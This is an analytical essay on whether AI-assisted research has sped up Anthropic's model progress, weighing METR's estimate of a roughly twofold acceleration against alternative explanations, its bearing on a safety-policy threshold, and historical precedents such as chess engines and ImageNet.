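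METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval leaves out uncertainty about the method of analysis. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

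Readers can't check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are a reason to trust the assessment less than a published analysis, but they don't suggest that its conclusion is too high or too low.

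The result depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the pace the same before and after. In Mowshowitz's view, internal models rule this out, and including them raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay refitted the chart to allow both a jump and a change of slope, the new slope was about 1.6 times the old one. Either a jump or a steeper slope can account for the same rise, but they lead to different forecasts.

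The public ECI scores are similarly ambiguous. The next table gives the average yearly gain between each company's first and last record-setting models in each period.

| Company | Period | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to April 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 to September 2025 | 12 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

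The last row ends with Claude Fable 5, which scored almost five points more than Claude Opus 4.8 had twelve days earlier. Ending with Opus 4.8 instead lowers Anthropic's recent pace from 22 points a year to 16. OpenAI's rates leave out a jump of 7.6 points between August and September 2024, when its first reasoning models came out. OpenAI's low rate before the jump depends on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain.

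The blogger nostalgebraist draws a different conclusion from this pattern in a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). On this account, the industry's 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic had a similar one about a year later. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic's acceleration could be the delayed gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody thought AI assistance had caused OpenAI's acceleration, so a similar change at Anthropic doesn't need that explanation.

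However, Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor from four months earlier. nostalgebraist's account is right only if Anthropic had the early gain from reasoning by then but did not begin large-scale reinforcement learning until months later. That is possible, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

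METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in the pace of progress as of October 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which matches 2^0.8. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. That does not rule out a contribution from compute used for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI doubled the effective labour and Anthropic doubled its research compute to match, progress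 would be twice as fast, and labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

This dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. If AI assistance gives a company's researchers more ideas to test, the company has a good reason to buy more compute. Tadepalli credits the compute with its own share of the gain, while someone asking what would have happened without AI assistance might credit AI with that share too.

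Doubling the overall rate of progress would take a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. If compute and better methods had contributed equally to progress, and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If methods had contributed two-thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

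Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally for finding better methods. On that assumption, labour would have to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about 4 to 9 times for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but staff reports are a weak check, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed importance of experiments.

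Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that if AI did not make researchers much more productive, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than before, for example because reinforcement learning opened up easy gains. That would make further acceleration more likely once AI does the research, though Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could limit it.

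The measured ratio now affects company policy as well as forecasts. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already passed an earlier warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Because different analyses of the same benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, the choice of analysis could decide whether the data show the doubling in pace that the policy specifies.

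### Changes of pace in longer records

Changes of pace are common in the older series too, and they go in both directions.

| Series | Period | Unit | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, leaders of the Swedish list | 1984–2023 | Elo points a year | 57 up to 2007, 23 from 2008 |
| Chess, leaders of the CCRL blitz list | 2013–2026 | Elo points a year | 51 up to 2021, 10 afterwards |
| Linear-programming software | Up to 2011 | Speed on the same hardware | 3,300 times faster by 2004, then hardly any gain |
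| ImageNet | 2010–2015 | Yearly fall in the error rate | 26% up to 2012, 34% afterwards |
| METR time horizon | 2019–2025 | Doublings a year | 40% more from October 2024 |
| ECI frontier | 2021–2025 | Index points a year | 8.3 up to April 2024, 15.5 afterwards |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 2024–2026 | Index points a year | 1.9 times as many from October 2025 |

The units differ, so the table can't show whether the ECI's acceleration was larger than the slowdown in chess. A bend in any series also may not reflect a real change in the rate of improvement. The 2008 starting point and the rise in draws both distort the chess ratings, so a bent line fitted to them would show a slowdown even if the engines had kept improving at the same rate.

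ImageNet is the closest parallel to 2024, because a new method, deep learning, brought both a jump and a faster pace of improvement. The series was too short and approached its limit too soon to show whether the faster pace would have lasted.
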